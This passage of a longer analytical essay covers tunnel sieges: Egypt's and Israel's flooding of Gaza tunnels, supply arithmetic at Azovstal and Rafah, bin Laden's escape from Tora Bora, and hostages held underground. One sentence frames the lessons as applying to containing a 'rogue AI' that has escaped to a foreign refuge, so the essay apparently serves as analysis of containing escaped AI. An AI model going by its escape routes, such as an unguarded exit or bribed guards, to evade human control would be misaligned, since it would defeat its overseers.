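Egypt, by contrast, aimed to collapse the tunnels by soaking the soil around them, so it could succeed even if they never filled. The porous ground that drained Israel's water away helped Egypt's water spread through the soil. Damp sand holds together because thin films of water pull its grains towards each other. Once water fills the spaces between the grains, that pull disappears and the sand can slump into the tunnel.

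Egypt also had an easier target. The border is only about 13 kilometres long and every smuggling tunnel had to cross it, so Egyptian engineers could soak a known strip without finding each tunnel. They controlled the ground on their side and could keep pumping for months. Many of the tunnels had weak linings, having been built to move goods cheaply rather than survive a war.

The effect of the flooding alone is hard to judge because Egypt also blew up tunnels and demolished much of its side of Rafah to create a buffer zone. The demolition removed the houses where many tunnels came up. Israeli forces who took the Gaza side of the border in 2024 reported finding tunnels that ran into Egypt, though Egypt said it had shut down the smuggling years before.

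Seawater can also damage the water supply. Gaza's main natural source is an aquifer, a layer of water-bearing ground beneath the territory. Overpumping, seawater and sewage had made most of its water unfit to drink before the war, but people still use the wells for washing and farming, and to supply small desalination plants, which cost more to run when the water is saltier.

Seawater contains about 20 grams of chloride per litre, and drinking water starts to taste salty at around 0.25 grams, so one litre of seawater can spoil about 80 litres of salt-free water. Keeping the unlined kilometre full for a day would put about 52,000 cubic metres of seawater into the ground, enough to spoil about 4 million cubic metres of fresh water if it mixed evenly. That much fresh water would supply two million people with 15 litres a day for more than four months. The actual damage would depend on the tunnel's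 depth and where the water went. The salt would remain long after the tunnel had drained, and rain could take years to flush it out.

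## Cutting off food, water and ammunition at Azovstal and Rafah

An attacker who can't destroy, seal or flood a tunnel network can still besiege it, but needs some idea of how long the defenders' supplies will last.

### The arithmetic of a siege

The number of days that a supply lasts is

T = S / (N × c)

where S is the stock, N is the number of people and c is the amount each person uses in a day. Suppose that a garrison of 1,000 has 60,000 daily food rations and 90,000 litres of water. If each person uses 3 litres a day, the food lasts 60 days but the water lasts only 30, so water sets the limit. The table shows how that date moves.

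| Change | Days of water |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 500 civilians join on the first day | 20 |
| 500 civilians join after 10 days | 23 |
| The ration falls to 2 litres on the first day | 45 |
| The ration falls to 2 litres after 20 days | 35 |
| One delivery of 9 tons of water | 33 |
| A delivery of 1 ton of water every day | 45 |

Rationing helps most if it starts early, while the stock is still large. Daily deliveries of r change the formula to T = S / (N × c − r). If r is at least as large as the garrison's daily use, the stock never runs out.

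Medicine may run out before water. If the attacker wounds 20 people a day and the doctors have 400 treatment kits, they will use the last one on day 20. The garrison can fight on without medicine, but more of the wounded will die. The attacker also partly controls how fast the defenders use ammunition. Frequent attacks make them fire more and produce more wounded, who still need food and water.

The attacker rarely knows S or N and may also misjudge c, as the Americans did when they estimated the size of Iwo Jima's garrison from its water supply.

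### Stocks and extra mouths at Azovstal

The Azovstal steelworks covers 11 square kilometres and has water on three sides. Beneath it were 36 Soviet-era shelters with room for 12,000 people, and tunnels 8 metres down, some of which crossed the whole plant. The managers cleaned up the tunnels after fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and stocked them with food and water a week before the 2022 invasion, according to the Russian news outlet Holod. The Spokesman-Review's *Last stand at Azovstal* (2022), a New York Times reconstruction based on dozens of interviews, says the shelters held enough food to feed thousands of people for several weeks.

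The managers meant these supplies for workers and their families. They did not know that the army was also moving in, and by early March several thousand soldiers were sharing the plant with the civilians.

The exact size of the food stock is unknown. If it could feed 4,000 people for four weeks, it held 112,000 daily rations. About 3,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians would have needed roughly 300,000 between the start of the blockade on 2 March and the final surrender, even with the civilians evacuated in early May. Everyone would have had to live on little more than a third of a normal ration.

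Accounts from the shelters suggest hunger on about that scale. By late April, adults in one bunker got one meal a day, mostly canned meat mixed with water. In another, 43 people shared a daily soup made from two ration packs. People searched workshops and ruined homes for food until the bombing made those trips too dangerous.

Water was harder to replace. People drank the bottled mineral water that the plant kept for workers in hot weather, then collected rain when that ran out. A roof of 1,000 square metres can catch up to 10,000 litres from 10 millimetres of rain, but somebody has to go outside to fetch it. By May the fighters were drinking industrial water, often from radiators, and several people shared one cup a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *An Island of Hope*. Nobody can live long on so little, so this probably describes the last few days or the worst-supplied bunkers.

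### Helicopters and a satellite link

On 21 March two Ukrainian Mi-8 helicopters flew to the plant barely 20 feet (6 metres) above the ground. They brought anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles and a Starlink satellite internet terminal, stayed for 20 minutes and left with eight or nine wounded men. Helicopters flew seven such missions and evacuated 85 badly wounded soldiers. On one mission they also brought 72 fighters from the Azov Regiment, the nationalist unit many of the defenders belonged to.

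These flights could not have fed the garrison. Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that 16 helicopters delivered aid. An Mi-8 carries about 4 tons, so together they could have brought about 64 tons. If 3,000 fighters each use 3 litres of water a day, they need 9 tons a day, so 64 tons of water alone would have lasted them a week. Ammunition and medicine were better uses of the space because a few tons of either lasted much longer.

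The Starlink terminal may have mattered as much as the weapons. Before it arrived, the people inside had almost no contact with the outside world. Afterwards the fighters could send out videos of the wounded and the children, and their commanders could give interviews.

Sources disagree about when the flights ended. Budanov told the New York Times that they stopped after Russian forces hit a helicopter that had set out on 7 April and then shot down another sent to look for survivors. Ukrainska Pravda describes what seems to be the same loss but dates it to late April or early May. Budanov's date is more credible because he ran the operation and spoke on the record. If he was right, the garrison lasted almost six weeks without resupply.

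By then the defenders had few other ways out. A relief column had set off from Huliaipole, more than 100 kilometres away, with fewer than 20 armoured vehicles instead of the expected 80-plus. It turned back after 10 to 15 kilometres. In Mariupol, one marine battalion surrendered on 4 April, and the marines' commander later attempted a breakout without telling the other units. The Russians captured many of his men, along with tanks and ammunition that the rest of the garrison could have used.

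### A blockade with bombs

Russian and allied forces began to storm the plant around 19 April. Two days later Putin called off the assault and ordered a blockade, saying he wanted to spare Russian soldiers. On 25 April the Russian defence ministry announced a unilateral halt to the fighting, but the Azov Regiment reported 35 air strikes during the following night.

Aircraft, ships and artillery continued to hit the plant, and bunker-busting bombs began to weaken the shelters. A strike on the underground field hospital brought down its ceiling and buried patients and staff. After the last civilians left, Russian troops made a final ground assault, which the garrison also repelled. The order of 21 April therefore changed the siege less than it appeared to, and the 29 days after it don't show the effect of hunger alone.

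| Starting event | Date in 2022 | Days to first surrenders, 16 May | Days to last surrenders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 24 February | 81 | 85 |
| Blockade of Mariupol | 2 March | 75 | 79 |
| Last helicopter mission, by Budanov's date | 7 April | 39 | 43 |
| Assault on the plant | 19 April | 27 | 31 |
| Putin's blockade order | 21 April | 25 | 29 |

A Ukrainian presidential adviser spoke of 83 days of defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mariupol steel mill holdouts surrender, Russians in control* (2022). This matches the period from 24 February to 17 May, inclusive.

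### How the garrison came to surrender

Ukraine began trying to negotiate a way out for the garrison while the helicopters were still flying. On 29 March it asked Turkey to take the soldiers away by ship and keep the unwounded ones in Turkey until the war ended. Putin seemed interested at first but then insisted that the soldiers surrender.

In April Ukraine's chief negotiator, Davyd Arakhamia, obtained an offer from Russia. The wounded would go to a hospital in occupied territory, and the others would go straight to a prisoner exchange. The head of the FSB, Russia's security service, would come to Mariupol as guarantor. The commanders in the plant refused because they thought surrender would mean death. The government in Kyiv told them the decision was theirs.

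On 9 May, during a local ceasefire, Russian armoured vehicles took the commanders to the Russian headquarters to negotiate in person. The two sides agreed that Russia would keep the prisoners alive and together, would not torture them, and would prepare an exchange. The commanders then returned to the plant and the fighting resumed.

A week later Kyiv ordered the garrison to give itself up. The first 264 fighters came out on 16 May, 53 of them seriously wounded. According to The Star, Russia said 2,439 had surrendered by 20 May. A Ukrainian intelligence source put the number of prisoners at 2,449. Ukraine avoided the word "surrender" and said the garrison had completed its mission of tying down Russian troops.

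A lack of ammunition looks like the weakest of the possible causes. The fighters were still repelling attacks in May, and a source familiar with the talks said they had enough weapons to go on much longer. The shortage of water and medicine was more urgent. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that up to 30 people a day were dying near the end, and that even minor wounds were becoming infected. At that rate, all 2,439 would have died in 81 days, so the garrison could have continued for some weeks, but with many more deaths.

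Bombardment made this worse by wounding people faster than the doctors could treat them. The wounded also made a breakout almost impossible, because the commanders would not leave them behind.

Kyiv's order best explains the timing of the surrender. A fighter named Ruslan, who lost a leg on 16 May, said he would never have surrendered by choice. But Kyiv gave no such order in April, when the garrison was in better condition and could still refuse. Thirst and untreated wounds would probably have forced a surrender before long, and the talks on 9 May gave Kyiv terms it could order the men to accept.

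Russia didn't honor all of those terms. It confiscated the one Starlink terminal the prisoners were supposed to keep, and Russian officials threatened to put some of the prisoners on trial. It did return 144 Ukrainians, most of them from Azovstal, in a prisoner exchange in June.

Holding the plant also cost Ukraine's enemy time. As many as 12,000 Russian troops were tied up there, about four for each defender.

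### Trapped behind the Yellow Line

The siege at Rafah began when the ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025. Some Hamas fighters were still underground on the Israeli side of the Yellow Line, which runs through the city, and their tunnel exits now opened among Israeli soldiers. The Media Line's *Hamas Fighters Trapped in Rafah Tunnels* reports an Israeli estimate of 100 to 200 men. A prominent Hamas member in Gaza put the number at 60 to 80, according to Arab News.

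Most of what is known about the siege comes from the Israeli army, which chose which documents, interrogations and videos to release. The army wanted to show that the fighters were weak and that Hamas had abandoned them.

Hamas sources gave a different account in Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Some Took Part in Israeli Captive Handover’*. They said the men had already spent more than eight months in the tunnels and in ambush positions above them. During the truce of January to March 2025, the men came out, met their commanders in Khan Yunis and helped hand over Israeli captives, then returned to Rafah through the tunnels when the war resumed. The tunnels held little food and water. One source thought the men had probably also eaten food from abandoned homes and supplies that Israeli soldiers had left behind.

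For much of the war, couriers had moved between the shafts with food, water and handwritten orders. Hamas preferred paper because Israel could intercept radio and telephone calls. According to the Israeli army, the couriers were usually unarmed, often older men, and sometimes used donkey carts to look harmless. The army says supplies to the Rafah tunnels stopped when its troops deployed along the Yellow Line. Few civilians remained on the Israeli side, which made it hard for couriers to pass as civilians there.

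### The diaries of thirst

Soldiers searching the tunnels found notes, which the army showed to Ynet. *The terrorist diaries* describes them. In late October one fighter wrote that Monday was the first day with no food left except seven dates, and that the water would run out the next day. On Tuesday he wrote that he could hardly bear the thirst. A note from Friday, the fifth day without food, mentions a litre and a half of drinking water.

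If that Monday was 20 or 27 October, the food in this tunnel ran out 10 or 17 days after the ceasefire. Israeli intelligence officers thought the notes showed that the men were considering surrender. But the Friday note also celebrates an attack on two armoured personnel carriers and a tank, so at least some of these hungry men could still fight.

Other groups lasted much longer. On 9 February 2026, 122 days after the ceasefire began, four fighters came out of a tunnel and fired at Israeli troops, who killed them, according to Arab News' *Israel says killed four militants exiting tunnel in Gaza’s Rafah* (2026). Nobody survives that long without water, so the fighters must have had a larger store, caught winter rain or found a source the Israelis had missed.

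### Offers that nobody accepted

In early November the United States proposed a 24-hour safe crossing for fighters who handed over their weapons, and hoped this would be a test for disarming Hamas throughout Gaza. Egypt proposed giving the fighters passage to Hamas-held territory if they handed their weapons to Egypt and described the tunnels so that the tunnels could be destroyed.

A second bargain involved the body of Hadar Goldin, an Israeli officer killed in 2014. Ynet's *Surrounded and out of supplies* reports that Zamir, the Israeli military chief, said he would consider letting the fighters leave in exchange for the body. Hamas returned it on 9 November, but the fighters got no safe passage. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Israel backed away from informal understandings with Washington, while Netanyahu's office denied that he had ever considered letting the men go.

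Israel later offered to imprison the men and release them into Gaza after an unspecified time if they disarmed and promised not to fight again. Hamas rejected this, according to Al Manassa's *Hamas demands mediator intervention as Israel tightens its fighters' entrapment* (2025). Its armed wing had already said that the men would not surrender to Israel. On 26 November Hamas called the siege a "brutal crime" and a violation of the ceasefire, and asked the mediators to get its fighters home. Israel maintained that the ceasefire allowed it to attack armed men and tunnels on its side of the line.

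It is unclear whether an order to surrender would have reached the fighters in the Rafah tunnels. Hamas said on 23 November that it had lost all contact with them, as Al Manassa reported in *Hamas loses contact with fighters besieged in Rafah tunnels* (2025). But Israel's public broadcaster Kan reported that every group was in continuous contact with Hamas's senior military leaders, according to Israel National News' *Rafiah*. Each account suited the side that gave it, since Hamas would be responsible for attacks by men it could command. Contact may also have varied from one tunnel to another.

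### Killed, captured and escaped

More fighters started coming out in the second half of November. Over one weekend, 17 men left the same tunnel route, and Israeli troops killed 11 and captured six, according to the Israeli army statement *Locating Weapons and Eliminating Terrorists Hiding in Underground Tunnels*. One prisoner from that period said he had been underground with a battalion commander, about 30 other fighters and ten bodies. He said the men who left were looking for food and water.

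While they went hungry, Israeli troops were also collapsing tunnels, filling others with concrete and striking shafts from the air. Israel National News' *Nahal Brigade operates in Rafah* reports that soldiers found nine men dead underground, and that strikes or engineering work had probably killed them.

At the end of November Israeli forces killed the battalion commander, Mohammad al-Bawab, and his deputy. Cyprus Mail reported that by 4 December the army said it had killed about 40 of the trapped fighters. Israeli forces had also captured at least 14 in one week, and late in the month the army thought several dozen remained.

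L'Orient Today's *Scores of Hamas fighters escaped Rafah tunnels in the last week* (2025) contradicts these figures. It relays a claim in The National that 200 to 300 men had crossed the Yellow Line, some by bribing Israeli-backed Palestinian militiamen and others through collapsed tunnels that Hamas had repaired. Some escapes are plausible, but most estimates put no more than 200 men there to begin with, and fighters kept emerging for another two months.

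The Israeli figures can be explained without a mass escape. In late November Israel thought nearly 100 men were still underground, after it had killed more than 20 and captured at least 14, which implies a starting number of about 140. But the army may have calculated the number remaining by subtracting its kills and captures from an earlier estimate. If so, it would still have counted anyone who escaped as underground.

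The militias also hunted the fighters. On 31 January 2026 the Popular Forces, one of the Israeli-backed groups, captured a Hamas company commander, Adham al-Akar, and filmed him in his underwear. The group's leader announced that a firing squad would execute him, then withdrew the threat, according to Long War Journal's *Hamas renews threats against rival Palestinian militias in Gaza* (2026). Hamas's spokesman threatened the militias with a "dark fate" and accused them of weakening the trapped men.

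The siege had no formal end. On 23 February the army announced that its 7th Brigade had finished about three months of operations around Rafah and had killed dozens of fighters in tunnels during them (IDF, *Dismantling an Underground Tunnel Route in the Area Along the Yellow Line*, 2026). The fighters held out for 51 days after the ceasefire if organized resistance ended with the battalion commander's death, 122 days if it ended with the attack of 9 February, and 136 days if it ended with the army's announcement. The first figure is probably too low, because a company commander was still free two months after the battalion commander's death.

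### Why only one garrison surrendered together

By May, almost everyone at Azovstal was under a single chain of command. The commanders could speak to Kyiv, meet the Russians and bring their men out over five days. The Rafah fighters were reportedly spread across three separate groups of tunnels and lost their battalion commander midway through the siege. Each group had its own food and water. The Israelis were in effect conducting several small sieges, which ended on different days.

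The leaders outside also made different choices. Kyiv valued its soldiers' lives more than a few more weeks of resistance. Hamas wanted its men back but refused to let them surrender to Israel, which would have given Israel a propaganda victory. Hamas would not have ordered them to surrender even if it had perfect contact with the tunnels.

Both garrisons feared captivity, and hunger did not remove that fear. It led the Azovstal commanders to reject the April offer, and they accepted terms only after negotiating protections themselves. Israel gave the men at Rafah no comparable assurances. Colonel Adi Ganon, who commanded one of the Israeli brigades there, described their options as "they surrender or we kill them all". Egypt's proposal might have provided a custodian the fighters trusted more, but neither Israel nor Hamas publicly accepted it.

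Israel also had less reason than Russia to make a deal. Russia could free up thousands of troops by accepting a surrender, and another assault on the plant would have been bloody. At Rafah the fighters came out a few at a time, usually under Israeli cameras and aircraft, so Israel could wait with few casualties.

A few healthy fighters in Rafah could hope to escape on foot in one night, because Hamas-held territory began on the other side of the same city. The Azovstal garrison lacked that option because the nearest Ukrainian lines were tens of kilometres away and its hundreds of wounded men could not have walked there.

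## How al-Qaeda's leaders escaped from Tora Bora

In December 2001, hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters, including the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, escaped from Tora Bora on foot. Their caves fell within about two weeks of the start of round-the-clock bombing, but the United States had relied on Afghan militias and Pakistani troops to guard the paths to Pakistan.

### Small caves and an imaginary fortress

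Tora Bora is a section of the White Mountains about six miles long and six miles wide (10 by 10 kilometres), with narrow valleys and peaks as high as 14,000 feet (4,300 metres). The Pakistani border is a few miles to the south. Bin Laden knew the area from fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), he built a rough road there from Jalalabad, fortified natural caves, dug new ones and supervised the digging of tunnels between positions.

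Bin Laden returned to Afghanistan in 1996 and kept a retreat near Tora Bora at Milawa, a settlement of mud and stone with lookout posts, a bakery and a two-bedroom house. The New Republic reports that he took his sons on walks of 7 to 14 hours from Tora Bora into Pakistan and told them to memorize every rock along the route.

Time's *The Manhunt a Trip Inside Bin Laden's Caves* describes what a reporter found in the Milawa valley during the battle. One cave began as a narrow 20-foot (6-metre) passage chiselled into a steep slope. Two rows of sandbags stood in front of a 3-foot opening, which led to a small chamber with a dirt and rubble floor, some ammunition and two empty date boxes. The cave next to it was full of grenades and bullets. Days of bombing had left craters 20 feet deep outside, but the reporter thought anyone in the caves would have survived.

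The press had described something much grander. Epstein (2011), in *The Myth of Bin Laden Lair*, traces the story to 26 November 2001, when the New York Times printed a former Soviet soldier's memories of a well-furnished cave complex at Zhawar, a different site. The next day the Independent, a London newspaper, reported a similar fortress at Tora Bora, with iron doors, hydroelectric power and as many as 2,000 fighters, extending 350 yards beneath a mountain, which a later version changed to 350 metres down. On 2 December a television interviewer showed Donald Rumsfeld, the U.S. Secretary of Defense, a newspaper's drawing of the fortress, with bedrooms, offices and entrances big enough for tanks. Rumsfeld replied, "there's not one of those. There are many of those," but troops who later searched the mountain found no such fortress.

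Tora Bora was a large area of mountain with many small shelters and many ways out. The drawing made it look like a job for bunker-busting bombs, but the harder task was to surround it. It covered more than four times the area of Iwo Jima, and the attackers had only about 60 men per square mile.

### Two weeks in December

Bin Laden arrived at Tora Bora in November, after the Taliban government, which had sheltered him, lost Kabul. He probably had 1,000 to 1,500 fighters with him, though estimates ranged from 500 to 3,000. At the end of the month, four men from a CIA team climbed to a mountaintop with Afghan guides, saw several hundred fighters below and directed air strikes on them for 56 hours. Bin Laden later said that bombing around the clock began on 3 December. The Americans carried out as many as 100 air strikes a day and dropped 700,000 pounds (about 320 tonnes) of bombs between 4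 and 7 December alone.

Fewer than 100 American commandos took part, mainly to direct the aircraft. For the ground attack, the CIA hired two local warlords, Hazarat Ali and Haji Zaman Ghamsharik, who had about 2,000 men between them and distrusted each other. It was Ramadan, and each evening the militias went back down the mountain to break their fast, giving up the ground they had taken. One night al-Qaeda fighters crept back and left notes in the hands of dead militiamen. In the notes, according to Time, they urged the militias not to fight fellow Muslims and said al-Qaeda was waiting for the Americans.

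On 9 December a cargo plane dropped a 15,000-pound (6.8-tonne) bomb. A captured fighter later told interrogators that it had killed men deep inside caves. Time's reporter had judged the caves at Milawa safe, but those were different caves, and the bombs used there were probably smaller. Al-Qaeda members said the bombing also destroyed a trench that bin Laden had left a day or so earlier. The defenders were struggling by then, and a Yemeni doctor treating the wounded ran out of medicine and amputated a hand with a knife.

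The Americans could follow much of this by radio. Al-Qaeda used unsecured sets, and a CIA officer had taken one from a dead fighter. A CIA specialist who had studied bin Laden's voice for seven years recognized it on the air.

On 10 December another intercept appeared to locate bin Laden to within ten metres. Barzilai (2013), in *How Bin Laden Escaped in 2001*, writes that forty special operations troops set out after him an hour later. Their commander, a major in the Army's Delta Force who uses the pen name Dalton Fury, got to within about 1,900 metres of the spot. But a second report put bin Laden two kilometres from there, three of Fury's men were in trouble in a firefight, and Ali had gone home for the evening meal. Fury had orders to support the Afghans, not lead the attack, so he turned back. Two American spotters stayed on the mountain and directed air strikes for 17 hours, forcing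 al-Qaeda to retreat and allowing the militias to take important ground.

The next afternoon Ghamsharik told Fury that al-Qaeda wanted to surrender and needed a 12-hour ceasefire to come down the mountain. The offer was believable because Fury's team had heard bin Laden tell his men that they could give up. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war under General Tommy Franks, suspected a trick and refused to back the truce. The commandos reluctantly paused the bombing overnight anyway, to avoid killing men who were surrendering. By morning nobody had come down. Intelligence officials later estimated that as many as 800 fighters had escaped that night.

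Accounts differ on when this happened. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tora Bora* (2011) puts the pause after 14 December, and The Cove, a professional site run by the Australian Army, describes a stand-off over a surrender on 16 December. The committee's date is more reliable because it comes from Fury himself and the military's official history.

Bin Laden stayed a few days longer. He wrote his will on 14 December and left around the 16th, on foot and horseback, with bodyguards and helped by Afghans and Pakistanis paid in advance. As the militias made their final assault, Ghamsharik told reporters, "This is Al Qaeda's last day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Routed, Militias Claim, but No Bin Laden*. Ali declared victory on 17 December, which makes the holding time 14 days, counted from 3 December. The attackers took only about 20 prisoners in the mountains and estimated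 they had killed 250 fighters.

### The guards on the way out

The bombing and the militias' attacks pushed al-Qaeda south, towards Pakistan. Ali and Ghamsharik had too few men to attack from the north and also hold the passes behind the caves, and they were not eager to do either. Henry Crumpton, who ran the CIA's campaign in Afghanistan, told President George W. Bush in late November that the Afghans were tired, cold and "just not invested in getting bin Laden".

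Franks had reason to trust this method, which had just driven the Taliban from most of the country. But a militia that captured a city got to run it, while one guarding a snowy pass gained little by stopping foreigners who were leaving anyway. Some of the Afghans did want the $25 million the United States had offered for bin Laden. However, only whoever caught him would collect it, probably after a dangerous fight, while a guard could take a bribe for doing nothing.

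Pakistan had about 4,000 regular soldiers along the border, plus the Frontier Corps, a loosely organized local force. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, Franks's deputy, later wrote that the corps was ill-equipped for the job and that bin Laden had funded people in the area for years. The Cove says drone footage showed Pakistani soldiers taking bribes to let fighters through. On 13 December, Pakistani militants attacked India's parliament. India moved hundreds of thousands of troops to its border with Pakistan, and Pakistan had to respond just as bin Laden was preparing to leave.

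Fury suggested two ways to close the passes without a large force. His men could cross the peaks from the Pakistani side with bottled oxygen and attack bin Laden from behind, or aircraft could scatter hundreds of landmines on the paths. A mine would stop the first group that reached it, and aircraft could then find and bomb the people behind them. His superiors rejected both plans. According to The Cove, they refused to use mines because allied countries had signed treaties against these weapons and threatened to leave the war. Traders and smugglers also used the paths, so mines could have kept killing people long after the battle.

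### Whether American troops could have closed the passes

The committee's report argues that the United States had enough troops nearby for a block and sweep, in which one force attacks while another waits at the exits. It draws on a study by Peter Krause of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As few as 500 troops would have begun the attack from the north, while about 1,500 spread out to the south, east and west. The report puts the whole starting force at 2,000 to 3,000, with reinforcements to follow. It lists these possible sources:

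| Troops | Location | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Marines | near Kandahar, southern Afghanistan | more than 1,000 |
| 10th Mountain Division | Uzbekistan and Bagram, near Kabul | about 1,000 |
| Army Rangers | Oman | one battalion, about 800 |
| 82nd Airborne Division | North Carolina | about 800 |

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report at the request of the chairman, John Kerry, a long-time critic of the operation, according to WBUR's *Senate Report*. Kerry had raised bin Laden's escape when he ran for president against Bush in 2004. Franks, a Bush supporter, answered that the charge "doesn't square with reality", as Bergen (2004) recounts in *Tora Bora*. Both sides had a political stake in the dispute.

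Franks argued that nobody knew where bin Laden was, since some reports placed him in Pakistan or Kashmir. Vice President Dick Cheney also called the intelligence inconclusive, although on 29 November 2001 he had said bin Laden was probably in the Tora Bora area. DeLong wrote in his memoir that bin Laden was "definitely there when we hit the caves", but less than two months later he wrote that bin Laden might never have been there. Asia Times reported that bin Laden left around 30 November, before the heaviest bombing.

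The evidence that bin Laden stayed is much stronger. Besides the radio intercepts, at least five prisoners at Guantánamo Bay said they had seen him at Tora Bora, and he described the bombing himself in a 2003 recording. Doubt about whether he was there was also a poor reason to leave the passes open, because hundreds of other al-Qaeda fighters were plainly there.

Rumsfeld mainly worried that a large American force would turn Afghans against the United States and cause an insurgency. DeLong thought the troops would end up fighting villagers. Fury partly agreed. The Cove quotes him as saying that a large troop deployment would have been "a major slap in Ali's face" and that the militias would have turned on the Americans or gone home. This was a real risk, although the militias were already leaving the battlefield every night.

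Fury also told the committee's staff that bin Laden would have left sooner if he had heard that American troops were surrounding him. Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda wanted the Americans to come. A Saudi explosives expert said he and his comrades had manned their trenches for five weeks in case they landed. Even so, bin Laden might have changed his mind once he saw the exits closing, so the blocking troops would have had to arrive first and quickly.

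Timing is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. Gary Berntsen, who led the CIA's team in the field, asked for 800 Rangers on 3 December. If they had arrived in a week, they would have been in place on the 10th, the day before the truce, but if they had taken two weeks, bin Laden would already have left. Krause thought the paratroopers from North Carolina could reach Tora Bora in less than a week, but Franks told Crumpton that assembling a large enough force would take weeks.

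"We didn't have the lift," DeLong told the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In a 2002 essay that the committee reprinted, Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, favoured sending troops but estimated that it would take several hundred flights over a week or more, and perhaps a new airfield for fuel. At 300 flights in seven days, an aircraft would have had to land about every half hour, day and night. The Marines were much closer, and their commander, Brigadier General James Mattis, said they could seal off Tora Bora. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only about 1,300 American troops were in Afghanistan at the time, spread over 17 locations, and moving the Marines would have meant giving up the hunt around Kandahar for the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, who in the end also escaped.

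Helicopters could have carried the troops part of the way up. A few months later, in a similar operation called Anaconda, American Chinooks flew soldiers over mountains of more than 11,000 feet (3,350 metres). But at Tora Bora in December, they might not have been able to land men near peaks 3,000 feet higher, with few landing places and al-Qaeda firing at them. A blizzard delayed Anaconda by two days, and eight Americans died in the operation. A storm at Tora Bora could have left wounded men stranded in the snow, and DeLong said there were too few medical helicopters even in good weather.

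O'Hanlon counted 100 to 150 escape routes along the nearest 25 miles (40 kilometres) of border. Krause's 1,500 blocking troops would have put 10 to 15 men on each route, with perhaps three to five awake at any time. So few men could not have stopped hundreds of fighters alone, but they could have called in aircraft, as the two spotters did on 10 December.

Franks probably could not have assembled a force of 2,000 to 3,000 before the truce. He could have formed a smaller blocking force from the Marines and mountain troops already in the region if he had ordered it by the first days of December. That would have made bin Laden's escape much less likely, but not impossible. Crumpton wanted more troops, but when Bush asked him whether Pakistan had enough to seal the border, he answered that nobody had enough "to prevent any possibility of escape in a region like that".

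### Why one open path was enough

One weak exit or uncommitted guard can defeat a siege that is strong everywhere else. Suppose there are 100 paths, and the guards on 99 of them would each stop a fugitive nine times out of ten. The guard on the last path takes bribes. A fugitive who picks a path at random is caught 89 percent of the time, but one who knows about the bribe always gets away, however many soldiers are added to the other 99 paths.

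Bin Laden was close to the second kind of fugitive. He had walked the trails for years and had paid helpers on both sides of the border. Because of the border, the last guards answered to another government. The same difficulty could arise again if a rogue AI's refuge lay in a foreign country.

The cordon did catch other people. Franks testified that Pakistani soldiers reported capturing as many as 300 fighters who had fled Tora Bora. Both figures are rough, but if 800 got out on the night of the truce, 300 would be more than a third of them. That was a fair result against ordinary fighters, but the Americans most wanted the leaders, who had the best guides and the most money. American commandos killed bin Laden in May 2011 in an ordinary house in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad.

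## Hostages and civilians in and above the tunnels

Few civilians lived among the caves at Tora Bora, so American aircraft could bomb the area day and night. Most tunnel networks have people in or near them who are not fighting, and their presence can constrain an attack in three ways.

If defenders hold hostages inside, the attacker wants them alive. Bombs, smoke, flooding and sealed entrances threaten the hostages, and so do their guards. Civilians who shelter in a complex share the fighters' air, food and water, so a siege harms them too, although they may be able to leave if both sides hold their fire. If civilians live above a tunnel, the attacker has to use smaller bombs and demolition charges to avoid killing them. They can move away, but the attacker has to wait for them to leave or force them out.

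### Hostages in Gaza

Hamas and its allies took 251 people into Gaza on 7 October 2023 and kept many of them underground. According to the Modern War Institute, Israel considered whether hostages or civilians might be present before it bombed a tunnel. This could protect hostages only when Israel knew where they were. In November 2023 its aircraft bombed a tunnel in northern Gaza to kill a Hamas brigade commander, and a month later troops found the bodies of three hostages there. The army eventually concluded that the strike had probably killed them and said it had not known they were inside.

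Flooding carried a similar risk. In December 2023, freed hostages complained to Israel's war cabinet about plans to pump seawater into tunnels where others might still be held. An Israeli officer told John Spencer that one small tunnel took two weeks to fill before any fighters came out. In that time, captors could have moved any hostages to another tunnel or left them behind in the water.

Soldiers who entered the tunnels risked prompting the guards to kill the hostages. On 27 August 2024 Israeli troops found a hostage, Qaid Farhan al-Qadi, alone in a tunnel in southern Gaza. Four days later, about a kilometre away, they found the bodies of six others in a tunnel beneath Rafah. Their captors had shot them at close range, probably on 29 August. An Israeli military inquiry concluded that the army's operations nearby had influenced the decision to kill them, although the troops had been advancing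 cautiously. Hamas's armed wing said its guards had been under new instructions for dealing with approaching troops since June, when Israeli forces rescued four hostages from buildings in Nuseirat, in central Gaza.

In all, 168 hostages came out alive, including two men whom Hamas had held since before the war.

| How they got out | Living hostages |
|---|---|
| Releases in October 2023, before any truce | 4 |
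| Truce of November 2023 | 105 |
| Truce of January to March 2025 | 30 |
| Single release in May 2025 | 1 |
| Ceasefire of October 2025 | 20 |
| Israeli raids | 8 |

The three truces freed 155 people, while the raids freed eight. Al-Qadi appears to have been the only one of the eight whom troops found in a tunnel. Rescues above ground could also kill many people. Gaza's health ministry said the Nuseirat raid killed 274 Palestinians, while Israel said there were fewer than 100 casualties.

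The Israeli government argued that military pressure made Hamas agree to the truces, so the army may deserve some credit for those releases. But the same pressure contributed to the deaths at Rafah, and no raid freed a large group from a tunnel.

Holding hostages probably helped Hamas hold out longer. The Israeli army stayed out of parts of central Gaza for most of the war, reportedly because it thought hostages were there, and many of the tunnels under those areas survived. Hamas could also trade its captives for pauses in the fighting and for Palestinian prisoners. In October 2025 it released the last living hostages in exchange for a ceasefire that left it armed and in control of part of Gaza. But the hostages did not stop Israel from attacking. Israel resumed the war in March 2025 while Hamas still held dozens of them, alive and dead.

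### Families under the steelworks

Anna Krylova was working a night shift at Azovstal when Russia invaded Ukraine. She had brought her 14-year-old daughter because nobody was at home to look after her. They spent more than two months in the plant and moved further underground as the bombing got worse, she told Michigan Public. They left after the United Nations and the Red Cross persuaded Russia to hold its fire. The first group, about 100 people, reached the Ukrainian-held city of Zaporizhzhia on 3 May 2022. Four days later, Ukraine said all the women, children and elderly people were out.

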